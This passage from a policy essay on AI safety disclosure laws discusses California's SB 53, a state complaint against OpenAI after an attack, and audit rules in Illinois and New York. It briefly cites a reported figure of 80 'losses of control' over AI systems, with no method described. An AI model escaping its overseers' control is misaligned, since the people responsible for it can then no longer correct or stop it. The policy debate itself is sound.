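However, the complaint's title page cites California's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state also says OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and then answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If the figure of 80 losses of control is right, the state learned of them through an investigation after a highly visible attack. Under a disclosure law that worked well, officials would have learned of the problem earlier.

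Disclosure is easier to defend as a first step if further requirements follow. Illinois added an audit requirement, while New York dropped a testing duty that its legislature had already passed.

ARI's best argument is that if Congress passed a national law with only SB 53's duties and banned stronger state laws, it would cancel the Illinois audit requirement and could leave the whole country with only those initial duties for a long time. California can amend its law almost every year, whereas federal laws can take years to change even when most people agree that they should.
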